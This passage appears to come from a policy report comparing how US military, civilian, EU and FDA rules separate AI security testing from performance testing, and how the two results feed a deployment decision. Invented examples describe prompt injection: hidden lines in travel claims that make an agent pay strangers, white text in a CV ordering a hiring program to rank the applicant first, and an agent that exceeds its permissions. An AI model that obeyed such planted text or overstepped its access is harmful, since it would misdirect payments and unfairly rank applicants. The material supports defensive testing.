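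Developmental testing also covers more than attacks. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testers, recommends checking for unexpected behaviour and for whether users trust a system too much or too little, so that developers can avoid costly rework. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, say that developmental and operational testing of aircraft have traditionally been two phases that don't overlap. An aircraft that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes is cleared for use in the field.

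The military divides the work somewhat differently than a retailer would, putting survivability, which is about attacks, in the same layer as effectiveness and suitability, which are mostly about performance. The questions stay separate because each has its own test objectives and its own result.

### Why one layer can't replace another

The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), also known as Manual 5000.103, sets out how the layers fit together. It took effect in February 2026 and applies to all the department's systems, whether or not they use AI. Four of its rules keep the layers separate:

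- Cyber testing has to take place before every authorization decision, throughout the life of the system.
- The authorization process "will not replace or supersede" the cyber testing procedures.
- Cyber testing does not replace operational testing or realistic tests of survivability.
- The programme manager has to give the authorizing official all current cyber test results for every decision on an authorization to operate.

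The authorization process includes a control assessment, which can miss an attack that gets past working safeguards. Version A might look safe to an official who saw only that assessment. The official would learn from the test results that a hidden line had made the agent pay a stranger. The official could still accept the risk, perhaps on condition that a clerk approves every payment, but would do so knowingly.

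A system must complete whichever authorization it needs before the final review of its readiness for operational testing. It may therefore hold an authorization to operate before operational testers have shown that it does its job, so the authorization alone does not establish that the system is effective.

Cyber testing still measures a kind of performance. Before attacking, testers record how the system normally performs and may search it for signs of an existing intruder. They then measure how well it prevents and detects an attack and whether it can recover its critical functions in the time the mission allows. They also combine several weaknesses in one attack, since two minor flaws can be serious together. For the travel-claims agent, these tests could show that payments resume two hours after an attack, but not how many of those payments are correct.

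The Department of War lets cyber testers and operational testers share an event. The cyber testers can attack a system while the operational testers measure its ordinary functions and reliability, as long as each team sets its own objectives and evaluates the data independently. In a hypothetical exercise, clerks might use an AI agent to process 1,000 travel claims, 50 of which contain hidden instructions. The cyber testers would report what happened to the 50, and the operational testers would report the error rate on the other 950. Both teams would also want to know whether the attacks delayed or corrupted any of the 950 honest claims, which neither could learn from a separate test.

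The two teams save time and expensive equipment by sharing an event. They still write separate reports, so their results aren't combined into one failure rate that could let Version A pass.

### Test data that developers never see

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers the operational testing of systems that use AI. It deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with correct answers, such as photographs labelled "truck" or "tank". It distinguishes four sets of data:

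| Data set | Use | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model | Yes |
| Validation | Helps developers adjust the model's settings | Yes |
| Test | Measures the finished model's capabilities and limits | Yes, they share it with the testers |
| Independent test | Measures how the model performs in operation | No |

The independent set can't contain any examples from the other three. It has to represent real operations and allow for erroneous inputs, and it includes both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of example. The testers withhold it with the help of a "trusted agent", whom the programme manager appoints with them. They are supposed to enlarge the set over time.

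This secrecy matters even if the developers are honest. Suppose the developers of the travel-claims agent can see the 300 claims that will decide whether it passes. They notice that it mishandles three claims involving overnight ferries, and they add an instruction about ferries. The agent now gets all 300 right, but its error rate on claims nobody has looked at may have hardly changed. The 300 claims are no longer a fair sample of future work, because the developers used them to design the agent.

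The manual also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely the test data match the conditions in which people will use the system, because keeping the test data secret doesn't make them representative.

Operational testers also have to look beyond the model's accuracy and consider how often the system performs unintended tasks, how quickly it responds, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. If the testers have defined what an agent is permitted to do, counting unintended tasks could expose one that pays the right amount but uses a colleague's login to do it.

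For survivability, the same manual requires testing the AI itself against attacks, including poisoned data and inputs designed to deceive the model. An AI system could therefore be tested against attacks twice, first when cyber testers look for flaws that engineers can fix, and again when operational testers check whether a unit could still carry out its mission.

### The exclusion of generative AI

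The operational test manual doesn't apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or code, or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The Department of Defense said in December 2024 that it would update the manual when test procedures for these systems had matured. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, showed no change to the manual as of July 2026, so the exclusion still stood.

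The cyber manual has no such exclusion. In July 2026, a military chatbot was therefore subject to a detailed procedure for cyber testing, but not to the department's AI-specific procedure for testing effectiveness. Testers still had to check how well it worked under the department's separate manual on the operational testing of software, but they had to work out for themselves how to judge, say, whether a summary of an intelligence report was accurate enough.

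Some of the existing procedure would be hard to apply to a rented language model. Testers need access to the training data to check that it contains no test examples, and under the manual, programme managers should get it for them. A company that trained its model on a large part of the internet may refuse to share that data or be unable to search it reliably. Newly written test cases would avoid much of the problem, as long as the testers don't send them to the company in a form it can keep and learn from.

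The current arrangements may change. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) promises to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy and manuals. It also wants to greatly reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use data from the security authorization process in its operational assessments.

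That could find problems earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. A failed login recorded during a security assessment may well help explain why users later found a system unreliable. But reviewers could wrongly treat evidence collected for one question as an answer to another. The more closely testers work with developers, the more careful they need to be to keep the independent test data secret.

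### The push for speed

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders a memorandum setting out the department's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion for future purchases.

The strategy lists authorizations to operate, testing and certification as possible "blockers" to rapid use, along with contracting, hiring and limits on data sharing. It created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

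He argues that military AI is a race in which moving slowly is itself dangerous. Commercial models improve every few months, so forces that wait years for approval will fight with outdated tools. He wants to give operators AI, collect their feedback within days and update it faster than an enemy can adapt. In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

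This argument is partly persuasive. If an authorization takes 12 to 18 months and a supplier releases a new model every three months, the approved model will be four to six versions behind by the time anyone can use it. Newer models from the same developer often make fewer mistakes and resist prompt injection better, so a long security review can leave users with a less secure system. Field use also produces evidence about real requests that laboratories don't have.

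The comparison of risks is weaker as a general rule, because the balance depends on what the model is used for. Feedback can soon improve a model that drafts meeting notes, but an error by a model that picks out targets may go unnoticed until a strike hits the wrong building.

The department's strategy calls for measuring deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, with future funding decisions to depend mainly on usage and effect. Usage is a poor measure of correctness. Clerks might send every travel claim through an agent because it saves them an hour a day, without noticing that it underpays one soldier in 25. An accurate measure of the agent's effect on the mission would have to count the underpaid soldiers.

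The limits of the board's power are unclear. The military's test manuals are based partly on federal statutes, which the board can't waive, but many of the manuals' detailed procedures are department policy. The board might therefore be able to waive, for example, a rule about how testers store data, but not operational testing that Congress requires. Waiving a step in the security authorization wouldn't remove the separate requirement for operational testing.

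The department's new cyber manual requires more testing before authorization, although the under secretary for research and engineering can approve exceptions for some major systems. The same under secretary, whom the strategy put in charge of setting up the board, approved the manual six weeks after the strategy.

In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) repeated the call for speed and required "rigorous security and functionality measures". Its definitions of AI security and reliability are very close to those Avižienis and colleagues gave in 2004.

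The memorandum orders separate work on security and performance. Officials had 120 days, until early October, to write a strategy for managing AI risk that includes baseline security practices and to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI in national security. If those methods cover generative AI well, they could fill much of the gap in the operational test manual.

### What the critics say

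The most detailed criticism comes from Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but the two call the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue. They also want the department to grant provisional security approval by default to models that change quickly.

Their reason is that cyber security checks and capability evaluations "answer fundamentally different questions." A security authorization determines whether a program would endanger the network that hosts it, while a capability evaluation determines whether the program does what the supplier claims, in what conditions, and how it fails. The department can speed up the authorization by monitoring a system continuously instead of examining one fixed version for a year. They consider this acceptable only if the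 capability evaluation stays independent and nobody can relax it.

They argue that the department currently can't do that check at the scale it needs. Hegseth cut the staff of the operational test office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. A smaller office that works on responsible AI began to develop clearer test processes in spring 2026, then lost staff as well. Over the same period, the number of companies whose frontier models could run on the most highly classified networks rose from one to eight.

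A board that waives requirements can't fix this, because excusing a programme from a test doesn't provide the engineer or the set of cases with known answers needed to run one.

Kane and Chaudhry illustrate the stakes with Maven, a system that helps analysts find and rank targets. During Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, commanders used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The latest public test results date from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. At those rates, Maven would make 400 errors in 1,000 identifications, and human analysts would make 160.

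The 60% figure is not a reliable estimate for the 2026 campaign, because the system has had two years to improve and people were supposed to check its suggestions. No newer figure is public. Nobody inside or outside the programme can say how many of the campaign's identifications were correct, according to the article, and a security authorization couldn't provide that number.

An older case from the same article shows why testers also need to see what operators do when the system is wrong. In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. No enemy had tampered with the batteries. They ran largely automatically, and their crews had learned to trust what they displayed. The Patriot had been tested for decades, so even a long test record does not rule out such failures.

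Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a similar point about four earlier contracts for commercial frontier models. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, she says that testing and risk assessment usually take significantly longer than the contracts appeared to allow. She sees the cuts to the test office as a signal that the department wants faster adoption without the rigorous processes it has used since the 1980s.

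*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the January strategy, disputes that speed and oversight are a simple trade-off. It argues that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate. It also criticises a requirement that contracts allow "any lawful use" of a model, because this shifts risk management from the supplier to the government. If the government takes on that job, it needs more testing capacity.

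A proper performance test could fit within the 30-day target if testers already had several thousand secret cases with agreed answers. They could run a new model through the cases in a few days and spend the rest of the month studying the failures and running trials with users. Most of the work would go into preparing the cases before the model came out. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund this capacity, partly in independent research centres, so that the department doesn't have to rely on suppliers' own benchmarks.

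Security approval has also been hard to speed up. The January strategy calls for reciprocity, in which one part of the department accepts an authorization that another has granted. But Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which no decision-maker reported getting an authorization in under six months. Some said reciprocity still meant repeating the whole review.

### Civilian agencies

Civilian agencies also split the two reviews across two sets of rules. FedRAMP gives cloud services a standard security assessment that many agencies can use, but the assessment doesn't measure how often a service's output is correct. Each agency then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and issue its own authorization to operate.

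The White House Office of Management and Budget set the rules on performance in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deploying it, in a way that reflects the results they expect in real use, and to plan how to reduce the risks. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. An agency that can't examine a supplier's model can test it by sending it questions and checking the answers.

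Under the national security memorandum, rules for military and intelligence systems should be as consistent as possible with M-25-21, so the White House evidently intends the two sides of government to move toward similar rules.

The two civilian reviews differ in how much one agency can rely on another's work. Suppose two agencies rent the same language model from a FedRAMP-authorised cloud service. One uses it to help decide disability claims and the other to help inspect bridges. Both can reuse most of the security assessment, because the same servers, encryption and staff protect their data. But they can't share a performance test, because a model that is accurate about medical records may be inaccurate about cracks in concrete.

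An agency's duty to test an AI system can depend on how it uses the system. Using the FDA's Elsa to tidy up meeting notes would hardly count as high-impact, but using its summary of a drug trial as a principal basis for a safety decision could. The software, its security and the FedRAMP rating of its cloud environment would be the same in both cases.

Buying a model is also a separate decision. In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other agencies, announced that agencies could buy xAI's Grok models for 42 cents per organisation. The agreement set the price and terms but didn't establish that Grok was accurate or safe enough for any particular job. An agency that wanted to use it for high-impact decisions would still have to test it. Nor did the agreement by itself make Grok available on USAi, the platform GSA launched in August 2025 so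 that agency staff could try models from several companies.

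## How do European and medical-device rules require both?

The US rules for agencies mostly govern systems that the government buys or runs. The European Union's AI Act also regulates the companies that sell AI systems, and lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate requirements. The FDA asks makers of AI-enabled medical devices for evidence of both security and performance in a single application.

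The AI Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include AI safety components in certain regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. Paying shop refunds isn't on the list, so the invented example here is instead a program that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. A software company sells it to employers, who install it on their own computers.

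### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in all three respects throughout its life. The second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. The remaining three paragraphs set out the duties of the provider, the company selling the system.

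*Accuracy.* The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the measures it used, in the instructions for use. Suppose the hiring company tests its program on 2,000 applications from people whom experienced recruiters consider suitable, and the program wrongly rejects 200 of them, or 10%. An employer who read only that figure would not know that the program rejects 5% of the 1,600 applicants with a one-column CV but 30% of the 400 with a two-column CV. The program makes more mistakes on two-column CVs because it reads straight across the page and mixes up jobs and dates.

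*Robustness* means the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The hiring program's trouble with two-column CVs is arguably a robustness problem. Backup systems and fail-safe plans can help, for example by sending any CV the program can't read properly to a person. Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also deal with feedback loops. If the hiring program learned from which applicants employers hired, its data would include few successful people with two-column CVs, because it seldom recommends them, and it might then reject even more.

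*Cybersecurity.* The system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must deal with poisoned training data, components that have been tampered with, inputs designed to make the model fail, and attacks on confidentiality. This requirement would cover a line of white text that an applicant hides in a CV to tell the program to rank it first.

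Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" to mean resistance to attacks as well as accidents, so a high robustness score in a supplier's report could be evidence for either requirement. The provider needs to check which kind of input the testers used.

The provider also has to keep a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the file to include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the measures of accuracy and robustness, and signed and dated test reports. Results from attacking the system belong in the file too, because the item on testing also covers the Act's other relevant requirements for high-risk systems. "Cybersecurity measures put in place" is a separate item, which on its own would allow a bare list of safeguards, roughly what a control assessment checks.

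*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty is clear from the wording, which doesn't specify how accurate or secure is "appropriate". The hiring company has to decide whether wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant is worse than recommending an unsuitable one, and how often each is acceptable, because a test can only measure how often they happen.

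Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published separate guides for providers. The *Accuracy guideline* covers how to choose accuracy measures. The *Robustness guideline* covers how to limit the decline of a model or its data and includes a self-assessment questionnaire.

### Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act

A second law applies to the hiring program because it is software that connects to other devices or networks. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for such products, whether or not they use AI. To save companies from proving the same thing twice, its Article 12 treats a high-risk AI system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if three conditions hold:

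- The product itself meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, such as access control, encryption where relevant, and no known exploitable vulnerabilities at the time of sale.
- The manufacturer has the required processes for handling vulnerabilities, including an inventory of software components, regular security tests and prompt security updates.
- The manufacturer's declaration of conformity under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates the level of cybersecurity that the AI Act requires.

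The article begins "Without prejudice to the requirements relating to accuracy and robustness", so a company that meets all three conditions has satisfied only the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to add a matching rule, and stated that the relationship between the two laws should not change.

Under the third condition, ordinary software security is not enough. Under an explanatory recital in the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer's risk assessment should include AI-specific dangers such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. But the declaration is a short formal document, and the law's list of its contents has no obvious place for attack results. A careful manufacturer would include a reference in the declaration to a technical file that contains them.

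### One product under both laws

The hiring company could start with a threat model that includes applicants who hide instructions in CVs, an intruder who wants applicants' personal details, and a customer who supplies false hiring records for training. The Cyber Resilience Act lets the company include this security risk assessment in the one the AI Act requires, so it can keep a single document.

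The company then encrypts the stored applications, limits who can change the program, lists its software components and pays testers to attack it. An attack using hidden text succeeds, so the company changes how the program reads CVs and has the testers try new attacks. When the results satisfy the company, it signs the declaration, and the law treats the program as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement.

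None of this work reduces the 30% error rate on two-column CVs. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to protect the integrity of data against manipulation that the user hasn't authorised, but nobody has manipulated these CVs. The company still has to show that the program's accuracy and robustness are appropriate, which would be hard when it rejects nearly a third of suitable people because of their page layout.

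If the provider fixes the problem by retraining the model, the model may need a new conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a product meets the law. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires one after a substantial modification. If the program keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, so that customers can install a security fix without accepting other changes. This is harder with a model, because retraining the hiring program to ignore hidden instructions might also change how it ranks honest applicants. The company should therefore repeat the accuracy tests after a security fix.

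The company does the conformity assessment for this product itself. The AI Act prescribes internal control for every listed category of use except biometrics, and the Cyber Resilience Act normally follows the AI Act's procedure for a high-risk system. No outside body has to see the attack results or the error rates before the program goes on sale.

Products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, such as biometric readers, firewalls and smartcards, are an exception. If one of these is also a high-risk AI system that its maker could otherwise assess alone, the stricter procedure under that Act can require an outside body to assess it, but only for cybersecurity. The maker would still assess accuracy and robustness itself. A buyer who learns that independent assessors examined such a product could easily assume they checked whether it works.

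### Dates and missing standards

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 of the AI Act, for listed uses such as hiring |
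| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, including Article 12 |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 of the AI Act, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The hiring company will have to meet the AI Act nine days before it can rely on the Cyber Resilience Act's Article 12. If it first sells the program during those nine days, it will probably have to prove its cybersecurity under the AI Act directly.

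The reporting duty also treats the two kinds of fault differently. If someone exploits a vulnerability in the hiring program, the company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it. The duty doesn't apply if the company discovers the problem with two-column CVs, because no attacker has exploited anything.

If the company lawfully puts the program on sale before 2 December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only once the company significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private employer could therefore buy the program in 2029 without anyone having assessed it under Article 15.

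The European Union cited late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. European standards bodies are drafting one standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems (prEN 18282) and a separate one on accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2). Once the EU has formally recognised a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Following the cybersecurity standard would therefore create no presumption about accuracy.

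The delay matters most for biometric systems. According to the European Commission, their providers can choose internal control only if they have applied recognised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Under the Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation.

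### What the FDA asks of medical devices

The link between the two European laws doesn't apply to medical devices, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical-device regulations, which have their own security requirements. In the United States, one agency issues two sets of guidance for makers of AI-enabled medical devices.

The FDA issued its final guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices in September 2023. In June 2025 it added advice on section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a set of security rules for connected devices that took effect in March 2023. Its guidance on AI-enabled device software came out as a draft in January 2025. A draft only shows what the agency proposes to recommend, so a manufacturer should check for a final version before relying on the details. The FDA finalized a related guidance on planned changes to AI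 models in December 2024.

| | Cybersecurity guidance (final) | AI-enabled software guidance (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A threat model of the device and the systems it connects to | The intended use, patients and users |
| What the maker lists | Software components, including commercial and open-source ones | The sources and characteristics of the training and test data |
| Testing | Checks of security controls, vulnerability scans and penetration tests | Performance on independent data, with uncertainty and results for subgroups |
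| After release | Watching for vulnerabilities and supplying patches | Watching for changes in the data or in performance |

Unlike FDA guidance, which is not binding even when final, section 524B legally requires parts of the security work for devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Makers of these devices must give the FDA an inventory of software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. They must also supply patches on a regular, justified schedule, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks.

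The two documents also treat probability differently. The cybersecurity guidance says that manufacturers can't estimate the likelihood of an attack from historical data and should instead assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. The AI draft calls for conventional statistics, such as sensitivity with a confidence interval, which describe average performance on ordinary inputs rather than the worst input an attacker could find.

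Suppose a hospital uses a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and alerts a radiologist. Security reviewers would ask whether an intruder on the hospital's network could block the alerts, and whether one attack could affect many patients at once. Performance reviewers would ask how many collapsed lungs the program misses.

Suppose the test set contains 200 X-rays with a collapsed lung and the program finds 184, a sensitivity of 92%. It finds 156 of the 160 taken on fixed machines, or 97.5%. Of the 40 taken on portable machines, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to move, it finds only 28, or 70%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for portable machines runs from about 55% to 82%. The draft recommends breaking down results this way, by equipment and clinical site as well as by age, sex and other patient characteristics.

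The draft also has its own cybersecurity section, covering threats such as data poisoning and model theft. It refers manufacturers to the cybersecurity guidance for general recommendations, so the two teams at the X-ray company will need to agree on who tests for poisoned data.

### One application, two ways to fail

Makers of many AI-enabled devices apply for clearance by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. The electronic application form has separate parts for cybersecurity and performance, each with its own supporting documents. Reviewers can therefore reach different conclusions about the two, but the device gets a single decision.

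If the X-ray company submits excellent accuracy results without a software inventory, the FDA can hold up the application because the law requires the inventory. If it submits a complete security file but can't explain the misses on portable machines, the FDA can ask for more evidence about them. Either request can stop the review clock, and the company normally has up to 180 days to answer. If the evidence on either subject remains inadequate, the FDA can refuse clearance.

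The company might solve the performance problem by excluding portable machines from the device's stated use. That could be enough for clearance, although hospitals would lose the program where a quick alert may be most useful. Narrowing the stated use would not fix a missing software inventory.

### Who checks, and what the result means

The amount of outside checking depends more on the product than on whether the evidence concerns security or accuracy:

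| Product | Who assesses security before sale | Who assesses accuracy before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring program in the EU | Its maker | Its maker |
| High-risk AI product under the stricter EU security procedure | An outside body | Its maker, if the AI Act allows internal control |
| X-ray program in the EU, from August 2028 | A notified body | A notified body |
| X-ray program in the US | The FDA, from the maker's evidence | The FDA, from the maker's evidence |

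The third row could change because the Digital Omnibus on AI lets the Commission limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15, for products regulated by other laws that protect people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

FDA review gives buyers more reassurance than self-assessment, since a company can't decide for itself that its error rate is acceptable. But the agency mostly reviews tests that the manufacturer designed and ran. If the X-ray company had left portable machines out of its test set, reviewers could have asked why, but they wouldn't have had results from those machines. Outside review is also slower and more expensive, which is presumably one reason the EU reserves it for a minority of high-risk uses.

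The documents these procedures produce establish less than buyers might expect. An EU declaration of conformity is the manufacturer's own statement, issued under its sole responsibility, and the CE marking on the product refers to that statement. The mark has no separate symbols for security and accuracy and doesn't show whether an outsider checked either. A buyer of the hiring program would have to read the instructions for use to find its declared accuracy, and ask the company for the results on two-column CVs.

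FDA clearance means the agency found the device substantially equivalent to an existing one for its stated use. It doesn't mean the device has no vulnerabilities or will perform equally well in every hospital. The Epic sepsis model's results, for example, varied widely between sites. A hospital that takes most of its chest X-rays on portable machines should look up a device's results on portable X-rays before buying it.

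## How are the two results combined into a decision to deploy?

The FDA examines a device's security and performance separately but makes one decision about it. An organisation that deploys its own AI system has to do the same, usually without a regulator. A sound basic rule is to set a minimum for each review and require the system to meet both. The organisation also has to make sure both results describe the same version of the system, limit the harm in case one is wrong, and notice when either goes out of date.

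### Averages and separate minimums

Suppose one company scores each review out of 100 and deploys any system with an average of at least 75. Another requires at least 70 in each review. They would reach opposite decisions about all three of these invented systems:

| Invented system | Performance | Security | Average of at least 75 | At least 70 in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but easy to hijack | 99 | 55 | 77, passes | Fails on security |
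| Secure but often wrong | 60 | 95 | 77.5, passes | Fails on performance |
| Adequate at both | 72 | 72 | 72, fails | Passes |

Under the averaging rule, a point gained in performance makes up for a point lost in security, so a system with a perfect performance score needs only 50 for security to pass. But accuracy on honest mail doesn't stop a thief's email from working. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If security counts twice as much as performance, the first system's average falls to about 70 and it fails, but the second system's rises to 83, although it makes as many mistakes as before.

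Separate minimums also have a drawback, which is that a good system can miss one by chance because test results vary. If that happens 5% of the time in each review, and the two results are independent, a good system will fail at least one review almost 10% of the time. With twelve such minimums instead of two, it would fail at least one 46% of the time. The company should therefore set minimums only for failures it can't accept. It can use an average to choose between versions that meet every minimum.

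Scores out of 100 also hide what the reviewers measured. The retailer in the invented refund agent example could instead set two yes-or-no requirements: an upper bound of 1% on wrong decisions, and no tested attack that sends a refund to a new card or reveals another customer's data. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, reports one commenter's view that AI audits should stay as close to yes-or-no questions as possible if auditors could be liable for false assurance. Where no agreed standard exists, an auditor may have to weigh many factors. Publishing the audit's scope and method is then especially important, because two auditors could weigh the same facts differently.

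### Waiving a minimum

Deploying a system that has missed a minimum sometimes does less harm than waiting. Suppose a flood closes the retailer's call centre, and without the agent nobody will get a refund for two weeks. If the upper bound on the agent's rate of wrong decisions is 1.4% instead of the required 1%, the retailer could reasonably use it anyway and correct the mistakes later. It would have much less reason to waive the security minimum if testers had obtained other customers' addresses, because a leak would harm customers and the retailer couldn't undo it.

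A US civilian agency can waive one of memorandum M-25-21's minimum practices for a particular system in a particular context if following it would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation", according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Agencies must track their waivers, report them to the White House budget office and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. The National Law Review reports that the National Archives lets its chief AI officer grant a waiver only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination of the grounds.

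Few agencies seem to have used the waiver procedure. When the deadline for the minimum practices passed in April 2026, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and looked through their published lists of AI uses. The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. Its chief AI officer had excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The sentence FedScoop quotes from the public record states who waived the practice and that the budget office had been told, but gives no reason for the waiver.

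The same department had also reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The new classification may be correct, but reclassifying a system removes its minimum requirements without the written justification that a waiver needs. A company should therefore require the same signature for lowering a system's risk category as for granting a waiver, so that reclassification can't be used to avoid the waiver process. The Department of Veterans Affairs was more cautious with four of its high-impact uses, which it retired or moved back to pre-deployment.

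A waiver can excuse a system from taking a test or from reaching the pass mark. Waiving the test needs a much stronger reason, because nobody would then know whether the retailer's agent gets 1% or 20% of requests wrong. If the retailer waives only the pass mark, the person who signs still knows that the upper bound on the error rate is 1.4%.

The person who approves deployment should have the authority to accept the possible loss and no personal interest in the launch date. NTIA suggests that auditors check whether a sufficiently powerful decision-maker who is not involved in developing or operating the system has reviewed it. OMB, the White House budget office, requires agency policies to let agency heads delegate to appropriate officials the accountability for accepting risk. At the retailer, the finance director could accept a loss of money, but whoever is responsible for customer data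 should decide whether to accept a risk to customers' addresses.

The record should identify the version and its use, the minimum it missed and the measured result. It should also explain why waiting would be worse, list the interim safeguards and name the person who accepted the risk. It should give the date when the waiver ends, because otherwise 1.4% would in practice become the retailer's new limit.

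### From two reviews to a signature

Suppose the retailer creates Version C by adding two defences to Version A, which decides ordinary requests well. A filter sends suspicious emails to staff, and the payment tool can now pay only the card used for the order. The retailer could use six steps to decide whether to deploy Version C.

1. *Fix the version and the use.* The retailer writes down the model, instructions, tools, permissions, filter settings and policy document, and states that the agent will handle returns by email. Otherwise, the developers might correct a performance fault on Tuesday while the security testers are still attacking Monday's version. The retailer would then have two good reports about two different systems.
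2. *Run both reviews on that version.* A correction creates a new version, so someone has to decide which tests to repeat. The Department of War tells its cyber testers to make sure that fixes don't introduce exploitable weaknesses. The retailer should also check that a security fix hasn't changed how the agent decides ordinary requests.
3. *Rerun the performance tests with the defences on.* Defences can cost an agent useful work. If Version C makes no wrong decisions on 3,000 honest emails but the filter holds back 60 of them, about ten honest customers a day would have to wait for a person.
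4. *Test performance under attack.* The testers mix hostile emails with honest ones and see what happens to the honest customers. If a thief sends 200 suspicious emails and the filter catches them all, the thief gets no money. But the staff now have 210 emails to read instead of ten, and the ten honest customers may wait for days.
5. *Assign the findings that neither team owns.* Suppose the agent paid the right refund after opening a staff note that it had no permission to read. The retailer gives the case to one named person, with a date for fixing it.
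6. *Sign.* One person reads both results and the list of open risks, then approves or refuses this version for this use.

The retailer should choose its minimums, and decide how to count awkward cases, before it sees any results. Otherwise, someone could describe the 60 emails the filter held back as "excluded" and report a perfect score. A legal commentary on Mondaq about trial runs of AI agents recommends that the contract with the supplier specify in advance who evaluates the agent, what they compare it with, how long they measure it and what they do with excluded or failed transactions.

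### Linking each claim to its evidence

The person who approves deployment may receive hundreds of pages of test results. An assurance case makes these results easier to judge by listing the organisation's claims about the system and linking each claim to its evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a method for the US military.

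Their framework starts from the overall claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks, throughout its life. The developers break this into smaller claims and, before testing, decide what evidence each claim will need and who will judge it. They then test the system, fix the problems they find and test again until the people with a stake in the system accept the case. Afterward, they monitor the system to make sure the claims stay true.

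A test result supports a claim only with an explanation of why it is relevant. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, use a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin in which an argument links each claim to its evidence. A short assurance case for Version C, with invented results, could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports the claim | What could undermine it |
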